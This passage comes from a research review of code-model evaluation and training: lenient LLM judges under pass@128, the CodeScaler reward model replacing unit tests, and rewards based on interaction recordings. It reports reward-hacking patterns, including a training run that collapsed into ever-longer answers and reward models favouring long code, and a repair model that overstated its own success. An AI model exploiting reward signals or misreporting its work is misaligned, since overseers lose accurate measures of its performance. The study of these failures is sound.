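With one attempt, the judge detected the damage, scoring the judge-trained version 16 points below the original. With 128 attempts, the difference fell to 0.7 points, which is within sampling error. A lenient judge has 128 chances to approve a wrong answer. If it wrongly approved only 3% of the answers to a problem, independently of one another, it would approve at least one of 128 in 98% of cases.

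Fetanat also added a surplus bracket to some of the original model's answers. When about 60% of them had one, the judge's pass@32 fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The test-based score also fell only slightly, from 42.8% to 41.1%, because most problems still had an intact answer among the 32. Part of the insensitivity therefore comes from counting the best of many attempts, whether a judge or tests do the scoring. The two scores responded very differently only when nearly every answer had a surplus bracket: the judge's was still 91.9%, while the test-based score fell to zero.

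This incident doesn't show that training on a judge's rewards ruins a model, because the version trained on rewards from tests failed almost as badly, and both versions had written valid code in the earlier run. A damaged file or a loading fault could explain that pattern, but Fetanat cannot identify the cause from the surviving records. He treats the two failures as one incident because both versions came through the same release process.

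The gap between the judge and the tests is also misleadingly large. MBPP's requests do not give the function name that its tests call, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Combined with its HumanEval results, this would raise the model's overall test score from 44% to about 85% and shrink the gap from 53 points to about 12, assuming that the judge's score stayed the same. Fetanat did not repeat this run with the damaged versions, so their corrected gaps are unknown.

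His recommendation still holds despite these problems. Evaluators should report the share of answers that pass Python's syntax check alongside any judge's score. The check doesn't need tests or a sandbox. Removing approvals for invalid code cut the judge-trained version's pass@128 from 96.4% to 66.5%, while the original model's score stayed at 97.2%.

### A reward model that replaces the tests

Good tests are scarce and take time to write. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model can replace tests during training, and its results are the best evidence against requiring execution.

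They first trained a model on 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests, using the usual method of running its answers to determine rewards. They then used its saved answers to teach a second model, CodeScaler, to score passing answers above failing ones. CodeScaler also learned to give low scores to code written for a different problem. It then supplied the rewards for training new models without running any code. The table gives average pass rates on four sets of programming problems, so the results again depend on tests.

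| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Unit tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |

It may seem odd that a model that learned from tests can be a better teacher than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to finer scores. Their training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with those of the other answers to the same problem:

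$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If every answer fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of cases. CodeScaler can still rank those eight failures and move the model towards the most promising one. A training run that rewarded the share of tests passed would help check this explanation.

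The results also show that this approach can be unreliable. The other two reward models in the table did worse than unit tests. When Zhu and colleagues extended the training to 44,000 problems, SkyworkRM's run collapsed, with answers growing rapidly longer, and the model trained on AceCodeRM's rewards got steadily worse. AceCodeRM had still raised the smaller model's pass rate by about eight points on the original problems, despite doing little better than guessing on Jiang and colleagues' pairs. A weak model's answers probably contain cruder mistakes, which a poor judge can still recognise.

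CodeScaler also needed protection against rewarding broken code. Zhu and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer without a single, syntactically valid block of code, and converted CodeScaler's score $r$ into $\ln(1+e^r)$, which is always positive, so broken code could never receive a higher reward than valid code. Adding the same protection to SkyworkRM raised the LiveCodeBench pass rate of the model trained with it from 18.5% to 20.7%. With such a check, a reward model in Fetanat's experiment could not have approved his damaged answers.

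CodeScaler also depends on the quality of the tests behind its labels. A model trained with a version of CodeScaler that had learned from problems with automatically generated tests solved 11.6% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. With the version that had learned from reliable tests, the figure was 16.0%. CodeScaler ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues measured this on the same kind of answers it had learned from, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

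Its main advantage is that it works on problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new problems to add to the original 24,000. The smaller model's pass rate rose from 25.0% to 38.6% with the original problems and to 39.6% with all 44,000, so the new problems added only one point.

CodeScaler was also faster at picking the best of eight answers, taking 0.31 seconds per question compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that writes unit tests and runs them. Writing the tests took about two-thirds of the slower method's time. Running them took only about 1.1 seconds, so developers who already have good tests would save much less time by switching to CodeScaler.

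### Repairs and rewards from using the program

Contest problems have right answers, so tests suit them well. Chi and colleagues used their interaction traces to improve websites and games, which don't have right answers in the same way. The traces had already made automatic judges slightly better at predicting human votes.

In the first experiment, GPT 5.6 Luna tried to repair the 323 broken game requirements from the earlier verification test. It had five attempts and checked its own work after each one. It repaired 55.4% of the requirements when it could only read the code to check its work, and 75.5%, or about 65 more requirements, when it could also play the game. With only the code to read, it also overestimated its success by more, so it was more likely to judge a repair complete when the fault was still there.

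The stronger GPT 5.6 Sol made the final judgment on these repairs, also by playing the games. People had complained about the original faults, but nobody asked them whether the repairs worked. Chi and colleagues also had Sol check the repairs by reading the code alone, and the interacting version still did better. The result is therefore less likely to depend on using the same method for repair and evaluation. Still, the two models may miss the same faults, and Sol had missed 29% of the original faults in the verification test.

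The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3.5-9B to build websites. Chi and colleagues compared two reward models trained on people's votes on Code Arena. One scored each site using only its code, and the other using only recordings of random interaction with it. The researchers left out games, where random interaction works badly.

Both rewards depended partly on running the code. The voters' data contained no failed sites, so in both groups Chi and colleagues subtracted points from any site that didn't build or display. The comparison therefore shows what watching the site in use adds to reading the code and knowing whether the site builds and displays.

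On 600 new requests, 88.5% of the sites built successfully after training on the recordings, compared with 81.3% after training on code. The model trained on recordings also wrote 35.7% less code. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of code-reading reward models to favour long programs, which training magnifies. A reward model that never sees the code can't reward its length directly. As expected, each trained model also scored best on the reward model that had trained it, so neither reward fairly measures the other model's progress.

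Chi and colleagues report that training on the recordings raised the win rate against the original Qwen model by 6.7 points, and that quality was comparable to training on code. An automatic judge decided these wins using rubrics, and Arena had calibrated it to its own data and leaderboard. The judge compared only sites that had built and displayed properly, so the higher build rate did not count. They estimate that the gain is worth more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard, but this also relies on Arena's internal calibration. They describe one training run for each reward, with the same random seed, so another run could give a different gap.

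The rewards in this experiment were based on human votes, but people did not evaluate the resulting model. Arena could easily collect enough votes to do so. If the new model really wins 56.7% of comparisons with the original, about 440 votes, not counting ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
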